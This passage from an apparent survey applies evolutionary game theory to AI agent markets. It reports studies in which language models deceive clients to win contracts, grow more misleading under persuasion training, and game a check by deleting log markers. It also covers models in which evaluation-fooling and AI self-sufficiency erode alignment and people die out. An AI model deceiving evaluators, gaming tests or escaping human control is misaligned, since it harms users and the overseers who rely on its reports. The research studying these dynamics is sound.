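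A jump can also create a pair that small steps would never produce. An entrant at 0.9 in a market at 0.2 has an invasion fitness of +0.31, and an entrant at 0.2 in a market at 0.9 has +1.06. The two therefore coexist, with the heavy checker at 22% of the market. But with this cost curve, a later release between the two earns more than either. Small steps then bring the pair together until only one type remains, at 0.4. *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game* calls this evolutionary merging. If two very different agents share a market, the analyst needs to test intermediate designs before concluding that both will last.

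### Systems that design their successors

Adaptive dynamics assumes that new variants appear at random around the resident and that selection determines the direction of change. AI developers instead choose their variants, increasingly with help from AI systems. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models the extreme case, in which each AI system designs the next ones.

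Harris starts from the Price equation, a standard result in biology that divides the change in a population's average trait into a part due to changes in the types' shares and a part due to changes between parents and offspring. The same division is useful for following real releases. Suppose two agents each have half the market, with checking efforts of 0.2 and 0.4. A quarter later, their shares are 40% and 60%, and updates have raised their efforts to 0.25 and 0.45. The average has risen by 0.07, from 0.30 to 0.37. Users switching agents accounts for 0.02 of the increase, and the updates account for 0.05.

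If the trait is fitness itself, the part due to shares can't be negative, but the part due to redesign can be large and negative. In biology, the redesign part is usually small because most mutations are small. Mutations are also random and roughly reversible. An AI system, however, might design a successor that has little in common with it, and later generations are very unlikely to return to the original program.

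Harris represents the possible programs as an infinite tree. Each program can lead to several successors, with fixed probabilities that depend on how the program works. People can't choose which successors a program suggests, but they decide how much computing power those successors get. This amount is the program's fitness.

Fitness does not have to rise in this model, even though people reward it. If every program suggests only one successor, and each successor is slightly less fit than its parent, there are no alternatives to select from and fitness can fall to zero. Fitness also sometimes has to fall temporarily on the way to a much better design.

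A program's long-run success depends on its lineage exponent, the average factor (a geometric mean) by which its descendants multiply per generation. Suppose program A has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B has fitness 1 and all its descendants have fitness 2. After one generation, A's lineage is three times as large as B's. After three generations, the sizes are 3 for A and 4 for B, and B's lineage then doubles every generation while A's stays the same size. An invasion test at launch would have favored A, even though its lineage exponent is 1 and B's is 2.

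A descendant's exponent cannot be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes everything the descendant produces. Any branch whose exponent is lower than the original program's eventually loses its whole share, provided both exponents exist. An exponent may not exist if fitness alternates between high and low over longer and longer periods, because the average may never settle. In one of Harris's examples, the original program has fitness 1, its two possible successors have 1.5 and 0.5, and each later step changes fitness by half as much as the one before. The original's exponent is 2. The successor with fitness 0.5 has an exponent of 1, so its lineage eventually loses its whole share even if every later step raises fitness.

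### The locking condition

Harris proves that fitness reaches its maximum under two assumptions. The first is that fitness has an upper limit. The second, which Harris calls η-locking, is that every program has at least a minimum probability, η, of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only further copies of itself.

The proof compares growth rates. For any fitness level *a* slightly below the maximum, locked copies fitter than *a* multiply by more than *a* in each generation. The rest of the population grows more slowly, because unlocked programs fitter than *a* lose at least a fraction η of their offspring to the locked group, and the others have a fitness of *a* or less. The fit locked copies therefore take over. Since this is true for every level below the maximum, average fitness approaches the maximum.

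Suppose a program has fitness 2, 5% of its offspring are locked copies, and all its other descendants have fitness 1. The locked copies start at 5% of the population and double relative to the rest in each generation. After five more generations they make up more than half the population, even though almost every redesign lowered fitness.

Under a weaker condition, in which each program has a probability η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, the long-run geometric mean of fitness stays above η times the maximum, but average fitness may keep rising and falling. Locking doesn't guarantee good results if fitness has no upper limit, because an extremely fit new program can outgrow all the earlier locked copies and then produce mostly useless successors. A large share of the population may therefore be unfit at any time.

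Keeping an old version on sale unchanged is similar to locking, because users can go back to it if a redesign is worse. Developers that retire each version when the next one appears remove this protection, and the theorem then gives no reason to expect steady improvement.

Even when fitness reaches its maximum, people benefit only if fitter programs are also more useful. Harris shows that if average usefulness is bounded and changes smoothly with fitness, the population's expected usefulness approaches its value at maximum fitness. This doesn't help if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, because unfit programs become rare but don't disappear.

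### Capability and deception

Harris also asks what happens if people allocate computing power partly because a program has deceived them. In this version, a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving its evaluators. Successors inherit the two traits independently. Selection drives both to their maximum if the locking condition holds and fitness is bounded. This is because the highest possible fitness is the sum of the two maximums, and a population can't approach it while either part stays low.

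The size of the reward for deception affects only how fast deception spreads. Suppose capability is worth up to 10 units of computing power and deception up to 1. Among fully capable programs, the ratio of deceptive to non-deceptive programs rises by 10% per generation, so deceptive programs grow from 1% to half of the population in about 48 generations. If deception is worth only 0.1 units, this takes about 460 generations.

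The result depends on there being no trade-off between capability and deception. If a deceptive program lost 1.5 units of capability to gain 1 unit from deception, it would score 9.5 against an honest program's 10 and would die out. Making deception reduce capability by more than it gains could therefore stop it from spreading, as could removing its reward. Harris recommends removing the reward by basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement, but accepts that programs may still learn to exploit the tests.

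Harris's model leaves out communication and strategic interaction between AI systems, and it doesn't allow them to combine parts of different programs. Most importantly for invasion analysis, each program has a fixed fitness, whatever the others do, so the model can't produce the balance between checkers and non-checkers. Adaptive dynamics includes frequency dependence but assumes small, undirected steps. Neither approach covers a market with large, deliberate releases that affect each other's payoffs.

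### Selection, learning and search

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways a population can respond when conditions change. In Darwinian adaptation, each lineage keeps its behaviour and only its share of the population changes, as when users switch between agents that never get updates. In Lamarckian adaptation, lineages also learn and pass on what they learn. In agent-directed adaptation, lineages generate several variants of themselves, keep the best one and then continue learning from it.

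In their model, one of two conditions holds in each generation, and each condition rewards a different action. Individuals that choose the wrong action leave no offspring. A lineage grows fastest if it divides its members between the two actions in proportion to the probabilities, because one that bets everything on a single action dies out the first time the other is right. If the first condition has probability p and a lineage assigns a share f to the matching action, the growth it loses per generation is

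p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Lo and Zhao then raised p from 40% to 60%. One individual in 10,000 already had the new best behaviour, and the others still had the old one. They simulated how long the population took to remove 99% of the resulting loss:

| Mode of adaptation | Average number of generations |
|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 |
| Lamarckian, closing 10% of the remaining gap per generation | 22 |
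| Agent-directed, one variant per generation | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants per generation | 3.9 |

The Darwinian population adapts slowly mainly because the right behaviour is rare at first. The formula gives the adapted lineage a growth advantage of 0.081 per generation, so it needs about 114 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half of the population. Learning is faster because the other lineage improves itself, so the population doesn't have to wait for the adapted lineage to spread. The gap shrinks by 10% each generation and is about a tenth of its initial size after 22 generations. Because the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, it has by then fallen to about 1% of its initial value.

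Each extra variant helps less than the last, because no variant in this simulation can close more than half of the gap. Even with unlimited variants, the population would need three generations. Lo and Zhao find that if search costs money, agents should search more when variants are cheap, learning is slow or the problem is easy. An agent optimizing only for speed would generate as many variants as it could. Lo and Zhao compare this with the roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

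Learning also weakens selection because it reduces the advantage of the lineage that was correct from the start. If learning closed less than 7.8% of the gap per generation, the population would converge more slowly in the long run with learning than without it.

The large differences in the table depend on favourable assumptions. If one individual in a hundred had started with the right behaviour, the Darwinian population would have needed only about 84 generations by the same calculation. The model also assumes that every variant moves in the right direction, whereas in Harris's model a redesign can make things worse.

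Lo and Zhao relax the assumption about direction by giving the evaluator the wrong target. Suppose it rewards agents for approaching 50% when the best value is 60%. By the evaluator's measure, the agents improve as quickly as before and their error vanishes, but their true loss falls from 0.081 to 0.020 and stays there. Generating more variants only gets them to 50% sooner.

Selection can still correct the error if some lineage already has the right behaviour and actual results decide which lineage grows. But when the target is nearly correct, that lineage has only a small advantage. Here the advantage is 0.020 per generation, so the lineage takes about 450 generations instead of 114 to grow from one in 10,000 to half of the population.

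Automated tests can also measure the wrong thing, which limits how much Harris's recommendation would help. Lo and Zhao describe a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, the program that rewrites its own code. Its developers used markers in the log to detect when an agent falsely claimed to have used a tool. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers.

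## Market and social pressures that favour less aligned agents

Less aligned agents need only a small advantage to take over most of a market. Suppose half of a population serves its users faithfully, and the other, less aligned half grows 5% faster per round. After 50 rounds, the ratio of aligned to less aligned agents falls to 1/1.05⁵⁰, or 0.087, which gives the aligned agents a share of about 8%. With an advantage of 1%, their share would be 38%, and with 10% it would be below 1%. If users reconsider their choice of agent once a month, 50 rounds take about four years.

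The same arithmetic would favour aligned agents if they had the advantage, so the outcome depends on what people select for. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that selection acts on AI agents in training and afterwards, when developers, users and regulators decide which models to use, copy or ban. They distinguish selection from competition, because agents can compete even when nobody replaces the losers. For example, the agents in Anthropic's second-hand market competed over prices, but their owners hardly noticed which agent did better, so selection on price would have been weak.

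### How selection on one trait moves another

Few users would choose an agent because it is careless or deceptive. They choose it because it is cheap, fast or convincing, and carelessness or deception may come with that. The Price equation, which the previous section used to separate users' switching from developers' updates, shows how this works. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it as

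Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is any numerical trait, such as the percentage of faults an agent catches, and z̄ is its average in the population. A type's relative growth, w, is its share after the round divided by its share before. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures the effect of selection. It is positive if types with more of the trait grow faster and negative if they grow more slowly. The last term is the average change within types, for example through redesign, with fast-growing types counting for more.

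Suppose three coding agents each have a third of the market, and users choose by price alone:

| Agent | Price per task | Faults caught | Relative growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | $1 | 50% | 1.2 |
| Middle | $2 | 70% | 1.0 |
| Expensive | $3 | 90% | 0.8 |

After one round, the three shares are 40%, 33% and 27%. The average price has fallen from $2.00 to $1.87. The average percentage of faults caught has also fallen, from 70% to 67.3%, although no user was looking for an agent that misses faults.

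If growth depends only on the priced trait, and in a straight line, the effect on any other trait is

change in unpriced trait = change in priced trait × Cov(priced, unpriced) / Var(priced)

where Var is the variance. The fraction is the slope of the line that best fits the two traits. In this market, each extra dollar goes with 20 more percentage points of faults caught, so a fall of 13.3 cents in the average price lowers the average by 2.7 points. If the cheap agent caught as many faults as the expensive one, the slope would be zero and selection on price would leave the average unchanged.

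Gardner stresses that the Price equation is true by definition and doesn't predict anything by itself. It splits a change that has already happened into parts, and a covariance measured this quarter may differ in the next.

A trait can also be correlated with success without causing it. Hajduk, Walling and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘algebra of evolution’*, studied 3,808 nestlings of the superb fairy-wren, an Australian bird, over 26 breeding seasons. Heavier nestlings were more likely to survive their first four weeks out of the nest. But the inherited part of their weight had no detectable link with survival, which suggests that something else, such as conditions in a particular year, affected both. Similarly, a deceptive agent may gain users because its developer spends heavily on advertising. Average deception in the market would still rise, but a rival that copied only the deception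 would not gain users by doing so.

When developers select agents by a test, the outcome depends on how closely test scores correlate with the agents' true value. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated models that each held a set of "beliefs". Each belief had two random numbers, one for its effect on the model's alignment test score and one for its true value to the world. A belief was deceptive if it raised the score but had negative value. Models with higher scores left more copies. When the two numbers were unrelated, deceptive beliefs rose from an expected 25% of all beliefs before selection to 35% in the final population. When the numbers were perfectly correlated, no deceptive beliefs remained. Final test scores were about 0.4 in both cases, so a developer who saw only the scores could not have told the two populations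 apart. The simulation used no real AI models, so it illustrates the mathematics and is not evidence about how real models behave.

### Quality that nobody pays for

Pilgrim and colleagues produced this effect with real language models in simulated markets. Accuracy, which is the measure of alignment here, fell to an average of 10% over ten runs when the market charged for tokens and rose to an average of 94% when it fined wrong answers. In each round, all the agents in a market got the same problem, such as 60,494 × 65,125 − 15,306 × 43,936.

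Token use and accuracy are linked because writing out the steps of a calculation uses tokens and makes a correct answer more likely. The correlation between them was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and 0.78 in the runs without selection, so the markets did not create it. Prompts in the token market came to include phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while prompts in the other market included instructions to double-check work. In eight of the ten token-market runs, but in none of the runs without selection, all the final prompts descended from one of the 20 original ones.

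The runs without selection are the neutral control. Random copying makes the covariance in the Price equation zero on average, so the control's rise in accuracy from 38% to 67% must come from the other term, the rewriting of prompts, unless it was chance. Using the control as the baseline reverses the comparison between the two markets:

| Market | Final accuracy | Change since the first round | Difference from the control's final accuracy |
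|---|---|---|---|
| Fines wrong answers | 94% | +57 points | +27 points |
| Charges for tokens | 10% | −27 points | −57 points |

Fining wrong answers had about twice the effect of charging for tokens when measured from the first round, but charging for tokens had the larger effect when measured against the control, because it also counteracted the tendency of rewriting to raise accuracy. Subtracting the control's change gives only a rough estimate, because the market that fined wrong answers replaced fewer than one agent per round, while the control replaced two. Rewriting therefore had less opportunity to raise accuracy in that market, and selection probably contributed more than 27 points. Both markets still ended significantly different from the control.

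The fall to 10% accuracy also depends on nobody penalising wrong answers. The final averages give a rough estimate of the penalty that would have prevented it. Agents in the accurate population used 443 tokens per answer and were wrong 6% of the time, while those in the terse population used 160 tokens and were wrong 90% of the time. If a market charged 1 unit per token and fined wrong answers, the accurate type would lose less money once the fine exceeded 283/0.84, or about 337 units. If the fine were 500 units, as the researchers set it, buyers would have to catch about two-thirds of the wrong answers to give the accurate type this advantage.

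Buyers might catch that many errors in code, which they can run, but may catch far fewer in long research summaries. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that poor agents are less likely to succeed where buyers verify the work, but note that in some fields buyers can't or don't bother to. The correlation also depends on the task. An agent with a calculator could answer these questions correctly in a few tokens, and charging for tokens would then do little harm to accuracy.

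### Persuading the buyer

When buyers can't check the work, they rely on what the agent tells them, so deception can raise sales directly. Harris's theorem that selection favours both capability and deception covers this situation. Two experiments measured how language models change when they have to win over such buyers. In both, the models adapted or were trained, but no population of users copied the winners, so neither experiment tested invasion.

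In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had models bid against each other for contracts in 50 scenarios. In one, a client wants an online shop built within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days and the other needs at least $6,500, so neither can honestly promise what the client wants. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only the bidders' statements, and an auditor, which compared those statements with the bidders' true costs and abilities. After a session, the bidder reviewed the result and rewrote its own instructions once.

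The measure of misalignment is the share of a bidder's turns that contain a false claim. These are the results for bidders whose original instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception:

| Model | Contracts won, before | Contracts won, after | Turns with a false claim, before | Turns with a false claim, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 64% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 36% | 54% | 70% |
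| Grok-4 | 10% | 40% | 36% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 44% | 52% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% | 32% | 44% | 56% |

After adapting, all six models won more contracts and made false claims more often. But they had already made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions, so adaptation strengthened an existing behaviour. GPT-5's wins rose eightfold while its share of deceptive turns rose by only about a fifth, which suggests that it also became better at selling or at making its claims believable. Before adaptation, the two bidders' win rates added up to 12% at most, so the client seems to have turned both down in most contests. If so, much of the improvement came from contracts that neither bidder had been winning, and doesn't measure success against a rival.

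Ying and colleagues also advised some agents not to lie, in ten of the scenarios. By the researchers' own measure, these agents still made false claims in about 40% of their turns. Gemini and Kimi made more than five per session with the advice, compared with fewer than four for agents that adapted without it. The agents' original instructions had allowed them to misrepresent themselves, which may be why the advice didn't stop them. Gemini won every contract with the advice, and the researchers conclude that honesty can win but takes more rhetorical effort. However, their comparison is between two groups of agents that both made false claims.

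The paper calls deception evolutionarily stable, but it doesn't report the contests that would test this. If every contract goes to one of two bidders, the test requires only the probability p that a deceptive bidder beats an honest one. A bidder wins half of its contests against its own type, on average. A rare deceptive bidder among honest ones therefore has an invasion fitness of p − 1/2, and a rare honest bidder among deceptive ones has 1/2 − p. Whichever type wins more than half of the contests between the two displaces the other.

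Even a good estimate of p would leave out what happens after the client signs. The bidder that needs $6,500 loses at least $1,500 if it does the job for $5,000. The bidder that delivers a week late may not be hired again. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation may not capture long-term reputation. This omission would matter less in markets with few repeat customers and no public reviews.

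El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products, campaign for political candidates and post about the news. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote competing messages, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini each chose the one they preferred. Training made the model more likely to write messages like the winners. In the version shown below, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of each message. El and Zou then compared the trained and untrained models on 1,024 new items per task and had GPT-4o flag misleading messages.

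| Task and measure | Model | Trained model's win rate against the untrained one | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
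| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The share of misleading messages rose in five of the six rows, despite the models' instructions to stay truthful. The paper's headline figures are relative increases, which look large when the starting rate is low. Its 188.6% rise in disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% on social media. Its 14% rise in deceptive marketing is Llama's increase from 2.3% to 2.6%. That is a change from about 23 messages in 1,024 to about 27, which could easily be chance. Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation, so gaining popularity doesn't always require more disinformation.

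El and Zou repeated the experiment with a new audience of simulated people described only by characteristics such as age, education and income. Populist rhetoric, which they also count as misalignment, increased for both models with both audiences. With the new audience, misrepresentation in sales also increased on average, but election disinformation did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

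Real people preferred the sales-trained Llama's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This supports the finding that training made the model more persuasive. It doesn't show that customers would keep rewarding false claims after the product arrived, and the researchers note that real users might penalise invented facts.

Llama's sales results also show that a model can gain a large competitive advantage while becoming only slightly more misaligned. If sellers copy one another's models in proportion to sales, a rare trained model that wins 55.9% of its contests has an advantage of about 12% per round over the residents, which win 50%, and it soon takes over. But a complete takeover raises the share of misleading pitches only from 2.3% to 2.6%, because selection between two fixed types can't move the average beyond the winning type's own rate.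 For misrepresentation to keep growing, developers would have to keep training models for sales and each round of training would have to add more of it, but El and Zou tested only one round.

### Selfish agents in social dilemmas

Even buyers who can judge an agent's work perfectly may choose one that harms other people. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* mentions the programs that collect training data for language models. Some of them downloaded so aggressively from small code-hosting websites that the sites went down. Each operator got the data it wanted, while most of the harm fell on the websites and their users.

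In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues simulated 512 users who imitate higher earners. Each user has one of three models and one of two attitudes, collective or selfish. The models wrote their strategies in advance, from prompts that used words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" for the collective attitude and "selfish" and "opportunistic" for the selfish one. In each generation, every agent plays four games of 20 rounds. Users then follow the pairwise imitation rule, and those who switch copy both the model and the attitude.

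The researchers used three games. In the public goods game, contributions double and the whole group shares them equally. In the collective-risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half of the group contributes. In the common-pool game, heavy harvesting depletes a shared stock. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare is the group's total payoff on a scale from the lowest possible (0%) to the highest (100%).

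| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the public goods game, results differ between group sizes partly because contributors get back less of what they contribute in larger groups. An agent that contributes one unit gets back half a unit in a group of four, but only 0.03 units in a group of 64.

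The prompts made these agents selfish, and selection determined only how common the selfish attitude became. Random changes of attitude were equally likely in both directions, so without selection the collective share would average about 50%. Selection therefore caused the fall to between 9% and 19% in groups of 64, and the fall was larger when the researchers made users more responsive to payoff. At a selection strength of β = 0.25, the collective share in these groups was 23% to 36%, compared with 3% to 6% at β = 4. Hammond and colleagues note that researchers can measure selection strength, but that the result usually applies only to the population and setting studied.

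The attitude in the prompt is also a poor measure of what an agent does. In the common-pool game with groups of four, raising β from 1 to 4 cut the collective share from 56% to 12%, but welfare rose from 91% to 94%. At β = 4, Gemini agents with selfish prompts made up 87% of the population, and in small groups they managed the shared stock well. An analyst who counted selfish prompts would have reported a collapse in alignment even though users were slightly better off.

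The choice of model can matter as much as the selection pressure. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which language models played a repeated social dilemma over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Cooperation stayed at around 80% to 90% in Claude populations, while in GPT-4 populations it started at about 70% and declined. Gemini populations cooperated least. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that the experiment had no neutral control, so the differences could come from how each model rewrites strategies instead of from selection.

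The 512 simulated users have no brand loyalty, lose nothing by switching and can see roughly how well others are doing. Real users differ in all these ways, and each difference would weaken selection. Willis, Zhao and colleagues describe their results as indicating risks, not precise predictions, and do not say how long a real population would take to reach these outcomes.

Some selection could be harsher than in this simulation, because a developer may keep whichever agent ranks highest against its rivals. An agent can then benefit from harming its rivals even if it also harms itself. Qwen benefited in this way when one group of six was the whole population. Hammond and colleagues warn that selection on relative performance could favour aggression, deception and spite, as it may have done in human evolution. They leave open whether rewarding agents for relative performance makes them more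 prone to conflict than rewarding them for absolute performance.

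## Conditions under which aligned agents hold their place

In most of the cases so far, aligned agents lost ground because alignment put them at a disadvantage and they got nothing in return. To hold their place, their behavior must benefit them more than it benefits their rivals.

A benefit that every agent shares doesn't help an aligned agent hold its place. For example, a coding agent might report security holes in a library that all coding agents use. Reporting takes 5 units of effort per job and is worth 30 to every agent in the market, so the reporting agent gains 25 while rivals that don't report gain 30. The shared benefit cancels out of the invasion fitness, which leaves the reporting agent 5 behind.

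### A bonus for agents that buyers judge aligned

Now let buyers pay a bonus of 20 to each agent they judge aligned, and let their judgments be right with probability q for both types. An aligned agent earns 20q − 5 on average and a less aligned one earns 20(1 − q). The aligned agent's advantage is

20(2q − 1) − 5

which is positive only if q is above 62.5%. At 60% accuracy, aligned agents earn 7 and the others earn 8. At 70% they earn 9 and 6. The advantage doesn't depend on how common either type is, so aligned agents die out in one case and take over in the other.

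Buyers need better judgment when the bonus is smaller. With a bonus of 10, they have to be right more than 75% of the time, and with a bonus of 5, even perfect judgment only produces a tie.

To hold their place, aligned agents must be more likely to get the bonus than less aligned agents by over 5/20, or 25 percentage points. A test that passes 95% of aligned agents and 75% of the others is inadequate, because the gap is only 20 points. Accuracy as usually reported can mislead because it doesn't measure this gap. If 90% of the agents in a market are aligned, a buyer who calls every agent aligned is right 90% of the time, but pays everyone the bonus and gives aligned agents no advantage. Selection also narrows the gap over time, because the less aligned agents that pass most often are the ones that spread.

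This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule in biology, under which selection favours helping when relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost. Lo and Zhao make the comparison in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (November 2026), with people's accuracy in rewarding aligned systems taking the place of relatedness. But their main result concerns a case in which people give no bonus in ordinary times.

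### Alignment as insurance

The individuals in Lo and Zhao's model are AI instances, each a fixed amount of computing power that runs one copy of a reference model. Instances that share a policy, such as the copies of one model family, form a lineage. In each generation, which lasts between three months and a year, an instance can either spend everything it earns on making more copies or give up a fraction c of its earnings to provide a service to people. Lo and Zhao call providing the service aligned behaviour and spending everything on copies self-directed behaviour. A lineage's type is the share f of its instances that behave in an aligned way.

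With probability p, a generation brings a failure that hits all instances together, such as a flaw in shared weights or a loss of power. After a failure, instances need restoring. People restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s is the accuracy of their targeting. An instance that people restore leaves h_H copies, and every instance also leaves h_A copies through the lineage's own means of recovery. The average numbers of copies are:

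| | Ordinary generation | Generation with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned instance | m(1 − c) | s h_H + h_A |
| Self-directed instance | m | (1 − s) h_H + h_A |

Because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth wins in the long run. Suppose the failure rate is 2%, alignment reduces growth by 10%, m = 1.5 and h_H = 1, targeting is perfect, and recovery is possible only through people. A wholly self-directed lineage grows by 50% in every ordinary generation but disappears at the first failure, which comes after 50 generations on average. A wholly aligned lineage survives failures at full size and grows by about 34% per generation in the long run. A lineage with 20% aligned instances does better than either. It shrinks to a fifth of its size in a failure but grows by 47% in ordinary generations, for a long-run rate of about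 41%.

Alignment therefore works like an insurance policy that a lineage buys for part of its instances. Setting the slope of the average logarithm to zero gives the share that selection favours:

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

If the result is below 0 or above 1, the favoured share is 0 or 1. The ratio p/c is the value of the insurance, which rises with the risk of failure and falls with the premium. From this the formula subtracts the help that reaches self-directed instances by mistake, and then the recovery that the lineage can manage without people. For p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, the favoured shares are:

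| Accuracy of targeting, s | AI can't recover alone | AI's own capacity is 10% of people's | AI's own capacity is 20% of people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20.0% | 10.2% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 14.6% | 3.7% | 0 |
| 90% | 7.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Selection favours some alignment only if targeting is accurate enough,

s > [(1 − p)c(1 + h_A/h_H) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]

or, put the other way, if AI is dependent enough on people for a given accuracy:

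h_A/h_H < (2s − 1)p/((1 − p)c) − (1 − s)

In the numerical case, aligned agents hold their place only if people are right more than 85.5% of the time, even when AI has no other means of recovery. If people are always right, alignment still disappears once AI's own capacity reaches about 20% of people's capacity. If people are right 95% of the time, it disappears at 13%.

Rewards in ordinary times loosen these limits. If the reward is a fraction B of an instance's ordinary earnings, selection favours full alignment when (2s − 1)B is at least c, as in the bonus calculation. Smaller rewards also help. At 95% accuracy, a 5% reward covers less than half the cost of alignment but raises the favoured share from 15% to 31%.

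The insurance depends heavily on instances choosing independently, so that a lineage can include both aligned and self-directed instances. Lo and Zhao also give the conditions for a lineage whose instances all act alike in each generation, and so must be all aligned or all self-directed. In the numerical case, the accuracy needed for full alignment then rises from 85.5% to 99.4%, and the limit on self-sufficiency falls from 20% to 0.6%. Copies of one model often make the same choice, as in the game where too many Gemini Pro agents chose the same side, so the stricter numbers may be more realistic.

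The 2% failure rate is another weak point. It is only illustrative, because Lo and Zhao know of no record of failures that wipe out all AI instances except those people restore. In today's market, the nearest equivalent may be a security scandal that takes an agent offline, after which its customers decide whether to come back.

### How the protection disappears

AI lineages can learn to insure themselves. In the numerical case with 95% accuracy, each unit of resources that a lineage puts into alignment yields 0.9/0.10 = 9 units of recovery. If a unit put into its own backups yields more than 9, selection eliminates alignment altogether instead of reducing it gradually, because the lineage puts all its insurance resources into whichever kind yields more recovery per unit. The lineage still gives up about as much growth as before, but people no longer benefit from it.

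Growth in the number of AI systems can have the same effect without any new technology. Suppose people can provide a fixed total amount of repair, and AI's own repair capacity starts at 1% of what people provide per instance. If the AI population grows about twentyfold, each instance's share of human help shrinks until AI's own capacity passes 20% of that share. Selection then stops favouring alignment, however well people target their help. Lo and Zhao prove that the loss is permanent if AI can keep growing without human help. In a simulation where it could not, failures kept cutting the AI population back, and alignment returned each time.

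People can also stop evaluating. Checking which systems behaved well takes effort, while the benefits of aligned AI may reach everyone. If evaluators are right 95% of the time and everyone else restores instances at random, average accuracy reaches 85.5% only when at least 79% of people evaluate. If evaluators benefit no more from aligned AI than anyone else, selection steadily removes them, just as users who never checked did better than those who did while developers were safe. If evaluators keep part of the benefit for themselves, evaluation follows the threshold pattern and spreads only when enough people already do it.

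In Lo and Zhao's model, people inherit the habit of evaluating, so it changes over human generations. Real people also copy each other's habits, so they could stop evaluating within a few years.

### Some alignment may not be enough

The share of aligned behaviour that is best for an AI lineage need not be enough for people. Lo and Zhao describe the growth rate of the human population as

γ_H + Λ[fβ₊ − (1 − f)β₋]

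Here γ_H is the rate without AI, β₊ is the benefit of aligned activity, β₋ is the harm from self-directed activity, and Λ is people's exposure to AI, which rises as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If exposure can rise without limit, people need an aligned share above β₋/(β₊ + β₋). When benefit and harm are equal, this threshold is 50%.

With p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, insurance alone can keep at most 20% of activity aligned. People would then survive in the long run only if aligned activity helped them more than four times as much as self-directed activity harmed them. If it did not, and AI could outgrow people without their help, the human population would shrink towards zero even though selection continued to favour some alignment.

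Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of failure rate, cost, accuracy and required share, assuming that alignment earns no reward in ordinary times and that AI cannot recover alone. Selection favoured some alignment in 7.9% of the combinations, and enough for people to survive in 2.4%. Adding a reward worth 20% of ordinary earnings raised the 2.4% to 36.4%. These percentages depend on the ranges Lo and Zhao chose and are not probabilities of human survival.

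In this model, an AI population that depends entirely on people can't drive them to extinction, because as people decline they repair less, each failure cuts AI back further, and people recover. If AI is partly self-sufficient, the outcome can depend on chance. In one set of 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, the aligned share reached the required level within ten human generations in 52% of runs. Early failures helped people. One run with five failures in the first human generation ended well. In another with a single failure, AI grew before human help became valuable enough to favour alignment, and people died out.

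All of these results depend on an equation that assumes self-directed AI harms people, without specifying a mechanism. Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, and the useful part is probably that preserving some alignment requires less accuracy than keeping people safe.

### Penalties and the appearance of compliance

As long as people control which systems get copied, they can also penalize those they judge self-directed by copying them less. A light penalty fails because a system still gains more by misbehaving than by complying. A very heavy one can also fail if the evaluation makes mistakes, because some aligned systems are then penalized while a system that merely looks aligned escapes. Raising the penalty increases the harm these mistakes do to aligned systems but doesn't change what a system gives up to look aligned, so at some point merely looking aligned becomes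 the better strategy. In Lo and Zhao's example, with a 10% error rate, genuine compliance wins only when the penalty removes between 12% and 56% of a system's new copies. Better evaluation widens that range.

Alignment that people impose this way lasts only while something continues to reward it, but its decline can be hard to see at first. In three simulated cases, the aligned share still averaged at least 87% during the first human generation after controls ended, but its long-run values were 48%, 38% and 20%.

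### Learning rules of conduct under selection

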